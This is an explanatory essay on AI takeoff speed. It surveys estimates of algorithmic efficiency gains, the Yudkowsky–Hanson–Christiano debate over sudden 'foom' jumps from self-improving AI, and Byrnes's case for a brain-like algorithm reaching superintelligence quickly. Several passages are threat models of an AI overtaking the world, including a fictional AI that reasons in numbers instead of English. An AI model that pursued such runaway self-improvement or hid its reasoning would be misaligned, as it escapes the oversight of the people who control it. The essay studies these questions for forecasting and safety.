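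In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and the better recipes only as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Independent gains would have multiplied to about 44-fold, so these gains seem to overlap, as the architectural ones did.

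Small experiments like this one may overstate the importance of data for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has limited capacity and so gains a lot from careful data selection, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything useful. They also think that much work on model design kept training stable and affordable as models and computer clusters grew, a benefit their experiment could not detect. Most of their datasets were selections from the same collection of web pages, so this source of gains will run out unless synthetic data can replace it.

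### What is left for the learning algorithm

Byrnes, who expects a different paradigm to replace language models, tried to isolate the gains in the core learning algorithm. Apart from the transformer itself and the correct balance of data and model size, he estimates that the field has found less than a 10-fold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate includes 2- to 3-fold from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold from the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a 2-fold allowance for techniques they left out. He excludes methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers very important but cannot quantify. He also excludes engineering that makes better use of particular chips, because its gains end once a chip is used at 100% of its capacity.

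Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open-source model that matches the performance of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Training nanochat costs about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. He chose these factors to show that his account is possible, so they are not measurements. He describes himself as far from an expert on training language models.

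Byrnes takes the figure as weak evidence that researchers soon come close to the best efficiency an approach allows, and that larger gains require a different approach. If that is right, the small improvements to the transformer since 2018 are a poor guide to how much more efficient its successor might be.

### Why the annual rates differ

Estimates for recent models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach a given score on a combined benchmark index between 2023 and 2025. Across the different scores, this compute fell by an average of almost 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. The post's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

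This measures catch-up, or how little compute developers need to reproduce an ability that a leading model already has. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, greatly reduces that compute. The data are also noisy. At one score, the trend implies a 30,000-fold gain a year, and Epoch AI says such results undermine its trust in the method. Other critics objected that some of the models in the comparison, such as Grok 3, used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which made their successors look efficient. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowers the average to 44-fold but does not change the median. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained to do well on benchmarks.

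*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a very wide range of efficiency gains when it compared models of similar ability, but it had too few data points to test whether the gains depend on scale. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithmic progress is about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
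|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet on images, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given loss on text, 2012–2023 | about 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, reconstructed from experiments, with compute growing | 2.1× |
| Gundlach | Algorithms at fixed data and model size | 1.6× |
| Patel and Han | Model recipes and data together at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
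| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm only, since 2018 | about 1.3× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that algorithms make it about 3 times cheaper each year to run a model of a given ability. This is close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found for training, but the match is a coincidence. Byrnes thinks running costs have fallen mainly because of distillation, which has little to do with how fast training methods improve.

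### Gains that efficiency measures miss

Most of these estimates leave out reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to get models to reason at length. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that the first reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10-fold on difficult science and mathematics benchmarks. Those models use much more compute for each answer, which a measure of training efficiency leaves out. Forethought considers reasoning training probably the largest single improvement in AI performance of the past few years.

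Forethought also thinks that the gain from reasoning training depends on scale, because a model has to succeed some of the time before training can reward its successes, and small models level off sooner. No one has measured how the gain changes with compute. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it in 2019.

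Hernandez and Brown explain why efficiency measures tend to miss the most important breakthroughs. The first system to reach some level of ability is the baseline for measuring later ones. AlexNet therefore counts as a gain of exactly 1 in their series, although matching it with earlier methods would have taken far more compute. They similarly suggest that scaling up DQN, an early deep-learning system for video games, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They estimate that new abilities like these might represent a gain of 100-fold or more between 2012 and 2018, on top of the 25-fold gain they could measure.

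## Why did Yudkowsky expect sudden jumps, and what have Hanson and Christiano answered?

The idea that one discovery could push AI far above its trend is older than the transformer. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who debated it in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to overtake the rest of the world very quickly, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance through many small improvements across the economy. Paul Christiano defended gradual takeoff on other grounds in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and debated it with Yudkowsky in a series of published conversations in 2021.

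Yudkowsky's case has four premises. An AI can use its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. Human evolution shows no sign that each further gain in intelligence is much harder to achieve than the last. A few insights into how minds work can matter more than a large amount of hardware. And an AI could rewrite the machinery that does its thinking, which no human can do. Only the premise about insights directly implies a break from trend, while the others mostly imply very fast growth.

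### Reinvested intelligence

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared self-improving AI to reinvesting bond interest. An investor who spends the interest gains at a steady rate, so the total gain is y = mt, where t is time and m is a constant. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gets dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. People have so far improved technology with brains that stay much the same, like the first investor's fixed holding, while an AI that improves its own ability to do AI research is like the second investor. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would either die out, because improvements stopped leading to further improvements, or explode. Growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow case he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

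Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described the loop with k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. For an AI, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's example of a low k is an AI that gains only log(w) from w units of work on itself. If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises it to 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing.

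An explosion needs a k well above 1 and gains that the AI can reinvest immediately, by rewriting its software or renting more computers rather than waiting for new chip factories. Most self-improving programs don't meet these conditions. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky mentioned compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. A compiler can optimize itself, but this only produces a faster compiler that makes the same optimizations.

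In the Davidson–Houlden model, the returns to software R&D (r) also have a threshold at 1, so the model can be used to check how narrow the keyhole is. If r stays at 2 and p at 0.3, each doubling of software takes 10% less time than the last, and after ten doublings progress is less than three times as fast as at the start. If r stays at 0.8, each doubling takes about 5% longer. Both changes are gradual, so a wide range of returns fits through the keyhole. But both runs start at a pace that automation has already raised about eightfold. Yudkowsky told a commenter in 2008 that his claim was about pace, and that an AI would be either too slow or too fast for the "human timescale". By that standard, eight years of software progress in one year may already be too fast.

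### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting high returns is human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it turned apes into people in a few million years. He estimates that about 3.2 million years separate the early human relative *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step had been much harder than the one before, the later interval should have been far longer.

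Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about 20% of the body's energy. When more efficient neural wiring evolved, natural selection could have shrunk the brain to save energy. Brains grew instead, so he infers that better wiring had made extra brain tissue more valuable.

Yudkowsky also argues from population genetics that the benefits of mutations improving the brain cannot have become tiny as brains improved. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread among N individuals. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is about 6% and the time is about 875 generations. Mutations with tiny benefits would mostly have disappeared. He concludes that if natural selection got from chimpanzee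 to human without stalling, engineers, who can plan ahead, probably won't stall either.

This is an argument for high returns, and getting from there to a jump takes another step. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence might have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when the last gear is added. He said the human–chimpanzee gap suggested this only "lightly", since many adaptations can build up over a few million years. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, also from 2008, he preferred a chain of events. Modeling other apes might have led to better self-modeling, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded cleverness even more. In that version no single change was decisive, and the human lead looks sudden only on a long timescale.

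### Insight and self-rewriting

Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He contrasted it with creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, but never evolve a general ability to add. He thought human programmers with insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over their rivals. But insights do not repeat, so Newton could not have used his method of discovery again to produce a calculus twice as powerful. One successor to deep learning would therefore give one jump but would not guarantee another.

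Yudkowsky expected the decisive moment to come when an AI could do AI theory, which meant being able to rewrite not only its own code but also *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. This is close to an AI finding a successor to deep learning, although he wrote years before deep learning took over the field. He also thought unused hardware would make the jump larger. Chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second, while neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, and he thought people did not know how to use the chips for thinking. The right design could then turn existing machines into very fast thinkers.

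Yudkowsky also argued that an AI rewriting itself would break with all earlier history. Natural selection improved animals, and human brains improved tools, but the process doing the improving, which he called a "protected" level, hardly changed. Writing and science changed how people think, but only slightly compared with the brain itself. In a self-improving AI, every part of the process would be open to improvement.

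Yudkowsky never claimed to know exactly what would start a sudden jump. His 2013 list of possible triggers includes a basic breakthrough by human researchers, a population of programs that modify themselves, and someone with money running existing algorithms on an unprecedented amount of compute. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives new methods a larger role. Its fictional AI, Sable, has long-term memory, makes unusually good use of extra chips, and reasons in strings of numbers instead of English.

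Yudkowsky refused to turn any of this into a numerical forecast, because he expected progress to include bottlenecks and lucky finds that no equation could predict. That is a reasonable view of discovery, but it makes the theory hard to test.

### Hanson's case for many small gains

Hanson expects growth to speed up. He estimated from earlier economic transitions that the next one could make the world economy double every month to every year, but he doubts that one project could produce such growth alone. As Astral Codex Ten summarizes his view, AI would develop like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads, with many inventors building on each other's work.

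In June 2008, Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history in the post *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the largest accelerations should have come with such changes. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals, and thought that perhaps two of them fit. In human history, growth sped up by similar amounts with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, but Yudkowsky's theory seemed to make the arrival of humans by far the most important. Hanson also thought that farming led to writing rather than the reverse. He concluded that an AI able to change its own design might lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

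Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's measures, population and output, are poor measures of how fast useful knowledge accumulates. For example, if a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but needs 10% more energy, a fixed supply of rabbits can support fewer wolves than before. For natural selection, he would instead measure how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. That works for wolves but is harder to apply to farming or industry. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed everything up if past ones had no clear connection with past accelerations, and that question still has no good answer.

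Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees mainly by sharing knowledge across generations, a one-time gain that AI could not repeat. Yudkowsky replied in 2013 that humanity might be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly through speech and writing, he argued, whereas AI systems could copy them exactly. He pointed out that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing had supposedly used up the advantage.

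In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson gave more general evidence that progress is not very "lumpy". In every academic field, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Big ideas also need many small ones before they work well, which spreads out their effect. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, put the probability of the foom scenario at much less than 1%. He argued that foom requires a very large advance that improves many abilities at once and that one project keeps secret for long, and that each of these features is rare.

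The move from the LSTM to the transformer is a partial counterexample to Hanson's picture. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that it accounts for 72% of measurable efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, progress in this area was much lumpier than he suggests. The transformer was also broadly useful. But Google's researchers published it, and rival developers adopted it within a few years, so no company pulled far ahead. Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations making a big difference to a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, and the transformer should count as one.

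In Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, whether a takeoff is local or global depends heavily on secrecy. In his most extreme "local" takeoff, the first AI to improve itself explosively does so because of an algorithm that its developers have not shared, and other AI designs are too different to borrow its improvements. In the "global" version, AI systems trade improvements, and the whole economy speeds up together. He expected something closer to the local version, mainly because very large returns would turn a lead of a few days into a decisive one. He conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing ideas, which made the global version more plausible to him.

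### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky and Hanson a concrete example to argue about. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned the board game Go partly from records of expert human games, and used separate neural networks to choose moves and to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network and learned only by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human.

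In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by MIRI that October, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson's view. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program did better without it. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simpler design, instead of combining parts from many companies. Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human ability in about two years, with no self-improving AI involved. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

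Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he saw no reason to think that the last tool needed for general intelligence was close, or that finding it would be enough. In 2019 he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky overrated AlphaGo. In a September 2021 conversation he asked whether neural networks would make a noticeable jump on a graph of the strength of chess programs over time.

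Go is unusually well suited to machine learning because its rules are exact and a program can play millions of games against itself with a clear winner each time. Yudkowsky pointed out that human players had the same rules and still needed centuries to develop their skill. That supports his view that machines can learn much faster than people when they can practice easily and measure success reliably. It is little evidence about running a company or finding a new learning method, where each trial takes substantial time or money and success can be hard to recognize.

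### Christiano's case for weaker versions first

Christiano accepts that AI will eventually speed up its own development. But he argues in "Takeoff speeds" that AI which is fairly good at improving itself will come before AI which is very good at it. By the time the very good version arrives, developers will have used its predecessors for years and progress will already be fast, so there will be less of a jump.

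Yudkowsky's uranium example gives a reason to think that a weaker AI might give little warning of what a slightly better one would do. A pile with a k of 0.9994 looks almost identical to one with a k of 1.0006, but the reaction dies down in the first and keeps growing in the second. However, the reaction in the Chicago pile also grew slowly at first, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Crossing a similar threshold in AI is compatible with Christiano's view if experiments and training runs slow AI self-improvement in the same way.

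Christiano also doubted that there is an undiscovered "secret sauce" for intelligence, a single ingredient that would turn weak systems into powerful ones. Such an ingredient would be enormously valuable, so many people would be looking for it, and they would probably find less effective forms of it first. The history of the transformer partly fits this argument. Researchers were adding attention to older translation networks by 2014, three years before the transformer dropped the rest of the older design. AI Impacts' survey of past technologies also found that large jumps were uncommon.

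In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued that science scales "extremely poorly" with extra researchers, because they duplicate work, depend on a few leaders and follow the same funding priorities. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, added the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He argued that a problem that takes a long time to solve can still have a simple answer, since many proofs look elegant once found. The example is weaker evidence about learning algorithms, because companies have spent far more on improving those than anyone has spent on the Riemann hypothesis.

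Christiano replies that chimpanzees were not selected for technology, science or passing on culture, because these abilities did little to help them survive and breed. Fairly simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at inventing things, but selection did not favor those changes. Once human ancestors began to depend on tools and culture, selection favored these abilities, and they improved quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find such easy gains early instead of all at once.

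Yudkowsky had considered a related possibility in 2013, that selection for intelligence became much stronger among human ancestors. He thought this could explain why brain size grew faster over time, but denied that it could hide steeply diminishing returns, because mutations with tiny benefits would still have failed to spread. That defends his claim about high returns, but Christiano can accept high returns and still reject the jump. It matters more whether developers train for the abilities that count. Pretraining rewards predicting text, and later training rewards answers that a person or program can check. If finding a new research direction depends on something neither stage rewards, AI could be in the chimpanzee's position with respect to that ability, and a modest change in training could bring a sudden gain.

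Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave it about a one-third chance.

### The record since 2018

Large language models have improved mainly because developers trained similar designs with far more compute. This does not perfectly fit any of the three positions, but it conflicts most clearly with Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need a large collection of specialized tools. One design, trained on text, now handles translation, programming and mathematics. Hanson's timeline also looks too long. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and within six years language models were solving competition mathematics at the level of the best high-school students.

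Yudkowsky was right that simple general methods could replace accumulated human expertise, and he has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalized faster than he had argued in 2008. But he had also written that AI progress depended mostly on software, and that adding up future computing power was a pointless way to predict AI. In language models, training compute has grown faster than algorithms have improved, according to the main estimates, and forecasters who based their predictions on compute did well.

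Christiano sees the AI industry's growth as evidence for his side. In a 2023 exchange, he treated about $1 billion in annual revenue as a sign that models were already doing general work, and said he had raised his probability from 25% to 50% that scaled-up deep learning would soon transform the economy. He also said that if models kept getting more useful each year, he would become more skeptical of claims about a fundamental divide between them and real intelligence. A believer in sudden jumps can reply that a different kind of AI might still arrive during this smooth growth, and revenue from language models cannot settle whether it will.

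One of their bets has a clear result. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. This favors Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and both had thought the outcome unlikely.

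Self-improvement has so far looked more like Christiano's forecast. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off, with steady progress possible only in a narrow range between the two. AI already helps to build its successors, and progress has sped up without running away. But his prediction was about an AI that improves itself without outside help, and people still choose most of the research directions. He expected the largest jump to come when AI takes over that choice.

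## Is there an undiscovered learning algorithm far better than today's?

Yudkowsky expected the largest jump to come from an AI that improves itself. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a very sharp takeoff even without self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argues that the human brain uses a learning algorithm that language models lack and AI researchers have yet to find. He thinks one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system with this algorithm. He expects that once the new method did anything impressive, its developers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence.

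### A learning algorithm in the cortex

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, contains about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes thinks these units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and picks up vision, language and reasoning from experience. He makes a similar argument about the whole brain for readers who doubt this account of the cortex. The brain's design has to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees diverged. People used that one design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savanna.

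Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the cortical layers do, and the theories contradict each other. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let programmers build a simulation with human abilities, whereas existing simulations fall far short of that. He concludes that a powerful algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes also thinks that most AI researchers underestimate how general such an algorithm would be. People learning to control a new kind of robot remotely just practice, and they improve within hours. He expects that one AI design could learn any job the same way, which would eliminate the engineering work of adapting AI to each new job. Many researchers instead expect AI systems to take over that work.

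He thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that developers make up for this with ever more compute and engineering. He predicted that, whatever developers added to them, language models would never manage projects such as writing a business plan, founding a company and building it up to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He stated this as a belief and did not argue for it in the post, although his case for a sharp takeoff depends on it.

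### How little compute it might need

Byrnes guesses that a human-level system would take a thousand times less compute to train than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his guess implies about 2 × 10^22. A run on a single consumer card might take many months. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s (Nvidia data-center chips) and finish in a couple of weeks. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so ten would do about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in two weeks, which is close to the implied total.

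The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, which is more than 5,000 times what Byrnes estimates the new method would need. If he is right, the method would have a compute-equivalent gain of at least 5,000, equal to almost four years of growth in effective compute at 10× a year. The true gain would be larger, since those runs did not produce what he calls general intelligence. But his estimate comes mostly from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, so the size of the gain is as uncertain as those opinions.

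### Passing through the human level

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the research done after the new method does something impressive that language models cannot do, such as making a real contribution to AI research. Until then, Byrnes expects it to look like probabilistic programming does today, a small field with enthusiastic supporters and little influence. Most of the work would come during that earlier period. In the scenario *AI 2027*, language models need millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. Byrnes thinks the new method would take two years at most, and he does not rule out a single training run that goes from obscurity to superintelligence within a week.

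Byrnes expects such a fast climb because the new method would not learn by imitation. A language model learns to predict what people write and uses those predictions as its output. This quickly gives it much of what people know, but progress gets harder as it nears the limit of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Reaching the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more than extra training. A method that does not copy people has no particular reason to slow down at their level. Byrnes also argues that if the system lacked something it needed for superintelligence, it would not have become useful in the first place.

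Byrnes illustrates the difference with language. A person who hears a confusing remark asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to produce the same remark in the same situation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. One reader responded by citing a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents trained together without human text and developed symbols with clear meanings. Byrnes replied that those agents had almost nothing in common with language models. Even so, the experiment suggests that the difference depends on how a neural network learns, and that a successor might still use neural networks.

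Once a system reached human level, its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make a million copies and merge what the copies learned. Byrnes considers a Christiano-style objection that developers would use these advantages earlier to make up for a weak algorithm, leaving fewer for a sudden jump. He replies that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think of one. He also expects some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to become useful as soon as researchers understand the brain's design in outline.

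In July 2026, Byrnes added a note to the post about his own study of past progress, which found few large gains in the core algorithm since the transformer. To the extent that language models have needed a long series of small improvements, he attributes this to their dependence on data and compute. A brain-like method would not rely on human training data, and training runs that need little compute would let researchers test ideas much faster. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he says that such comparisons are not strong evidence either way.

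### Why the jump would not need self-improvement

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving AI divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. *AI 2027* assumes that this difficulty is high and rising, but that effort grows even faster because AIs do the research. Byrnes expects the difficulty to fall sharply after a paradigm shift, so ordinary human effort would be enough for a very fast takeoff.

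This is Byrnes's main disagreement with Yudkowsky. Byrnes argues that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, because both depend on the same general ability. Self-improvement might then shorten the takeoff further, but the critical part would already be over. He expects developers to reach superintelligence before they release the new system or even use it much themselves. In 2025 he thought this would probably happen within 5 to 25 years.

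If a new paradigm exists, language-model agents might find it before people do, and the discovery would then be one more step in a gradual process of AI improving AI. Byrnes doubts that they will, and expects language models to help with the search as programming libraries and search engines already do. He also says that he may not care who makes the discovery, because he sees the dangers of the world before the shift as a lesser problem that many other researchers already study. That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but who makes the discovery matters a great deal for how discontinuous the takeoff is. If AI agents had already sped up research many times over, the same discovery would put AI fewer years ahead of its trend.

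AI could also discover such an algorithm more easily if Byrnes's low compute estimate is right. If a full training run needs only ten chips, a company with hundreds of thousands of chips could have its agents test thousands of candidate algorithms at once. The agents would still struggle if they couldn't tell from early versions whether they were on the right track, which is roughly what Byrnes expects.

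### Weaker versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks a weak version of any new paradigm will come before the complete one, and that developers will combine it with language models and first run it at enormous scale. He expects someone to train a system that automates much of AI research, using a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

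Greenblatt thinks a simple algorithm could still be slow to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took years of research. He also sees no reason to give up imitation. Even if brains learn without copying text, developers could give a brain-like system 10^26 FLOP of imitation training on the best human data, and get useful results sooner and at a lower level of ability.

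Byrnes answers that adding imitation to brain-like learning would make the system worse. He argues that if people's brains made them automatically repeat whatever they heard, it would get in the way of understanding. He accepts that learning to predict what others will say helps people, but they can predict a remark without making it. Greenblatt thinks the distinction between prediction and imitation matters little, because human data in any form should make progress through the human range smoother. Testing a mixture of brain-like learning and imitation would settle the point, but no one can do that without the brain-like algorithm.

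The two also disagree about what AlphaZero shows. Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, partly with the help of human games and rules of thumb. He estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. A good player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5, so going from one to the other would take about 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI that matches top human experts, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take roughly 40,000 times more compute (10^(5.5/1.2)).

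If Byrnes's algorithm needed 2 × 10^22 FLOP to reach the level of a good human expert, training it with 300 times as much compute would still take far less than the largest training runs of 2025. Using 40,000 times as much would take nearly 10^27 FLOP, several times more than those runs. A sharp takeoff therefore depends both on how little compute the algorithm needs to reach expert level and on how much its ability rises with each further increase in compute, which nobody can measure before the algorithm exists.

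Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He thought smaller jumps were more likely, giving a 10% chance of a sudden advance equal to at least two years of AI progress (about a 400-fold increase in effective compute) before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance of one at any point before extreme superintelligence. He said people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

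### Affordable experiments at the scale of a brain

Another commenter argued that if language models stall, there is no good reason to expect a better paradigm within ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. Greenblatt replied that experiments have become cheaper. He estimates that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation in a lifetime. That much compute cost about $200,000 when he wrote, and he expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers can now afford many experiments at that scale. At the same price, a run of the size Byrnes expects would cost only about $13,000.

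Greenblatt put the chance of general intelligence within the next decade at about 20% if current progress stalls. A commenter asked why one lifetime should be the benchmark when evolution had so much more data. Greenblatt gave some weight to both, but less to evolution, which he considers extremely inefficient.

Cheap experiments make it more plausible that a small group could make the discovery. They also mean that many groups could already afford Byrnes's training run, yet none has found the algorithm. So either they are missing an idea, as Byrnes believes, or the brain's method needs far more compute than he thinks.

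### Doubts about a simple algorithm

One commenter noted that several newer architectures, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer without clearly beating it. They took this as a sign that all these designs share one bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. They also quoted Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience, as writing that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If that is right, the algorithm Byrnes is looking for may resemble the ones developers already use. Another reader replied that the shared bottleneck might lie in the whole approach. This is a fair reply, because developers normally train all these architectures to predict text by gradient descent, so their similar results are better evidence about changing a network's layout than about changing the way it learns.

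Several readers doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple. Greenblatt thinks it is probably far more complex than the core of a language model, even counting only the parts that learn. Byrnes's argument from the genome limits how long a description of the brain can be, and one commenter estimated that the relevant part of the genome is about a megabyte. But a short description can still be very hard to find or read. Byrnes agrees, and does not expect anyone to build AI by reading the genome. He also argues that much of the brain's complexity is irrelevant, such as the instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting.

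Another objection is that evolution works in small steps, each of which usually has to be useful in itself, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers could then find a few of them, build something fairly intelligent, and take years to find the rest. The commenter who raised this accepted that one of the innovations might provide most of the value. Byrnes replied that the cortex is the important part, and that AI researchers already know about the brain's other learning methods, such as learning from rewards and from errors.

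The order in which researchers find the pieces also matters. Another reader pointed out that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. Evolution's path to the brain may therefore have been much smoother than that of researchers trying to reverse-engineer it.

A reader who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer. On this view, the missing parts are in the rest of the brain, and general intelligence will be a language model with extra parts. Those parts could still bring a large gain, but developers could add them to systems that already work.

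### Has progress in 2026 changed Byrnes's mind?

In a February 2026 interview, Byrnes said he still had not installed the latest coding agents, but he accepted reports that they were impressive. He supposed he would once have been surprised by what language models could now do, and he had stopped predicting that they would "plateau". Chess programs keep getting better at chess, he said, and language models could likewise keep improving while remaining worse than people in other ways.

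Over thousands of years, people invented language, science and the modern economy without any outside source of training data. Byrnes did not think millions of language models could do the same if they were sealed in a virtual world for that long. Today's models keep new ideas in the text they are working on, and their weights stay the same. A model might come up with an important mathematical concept, but Byrnes did not think it could spend months building on that concept.

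A company could get around this by training each new model on what the last one discovered. Byrnes expects mistakes to build up, because a model trained on its own errors becomes more confident in them. This is a serious problem in fields where errors are hard to detect, but much less serious in mathematics, where a program can check a proof before a model is trained on it. Methods for updating weights are improving too. A reader replying to another post by Byrnes, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, pointed to work by Sakana AI from February 2026 on quickly updating a language model from a document.

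Byrnes's main view had not changed by mid-2026. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he wrote that people can figure things out in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He was sure that language models would never invent technology centuries ahead of ours, but he admitted that his view was hard to turn into specific predictions. He estimated that even if reinforcement learning used half of all training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns. One reader objected that general reasoning skills might take up far less space in a model than facts about bakeries and still determine what it can do.

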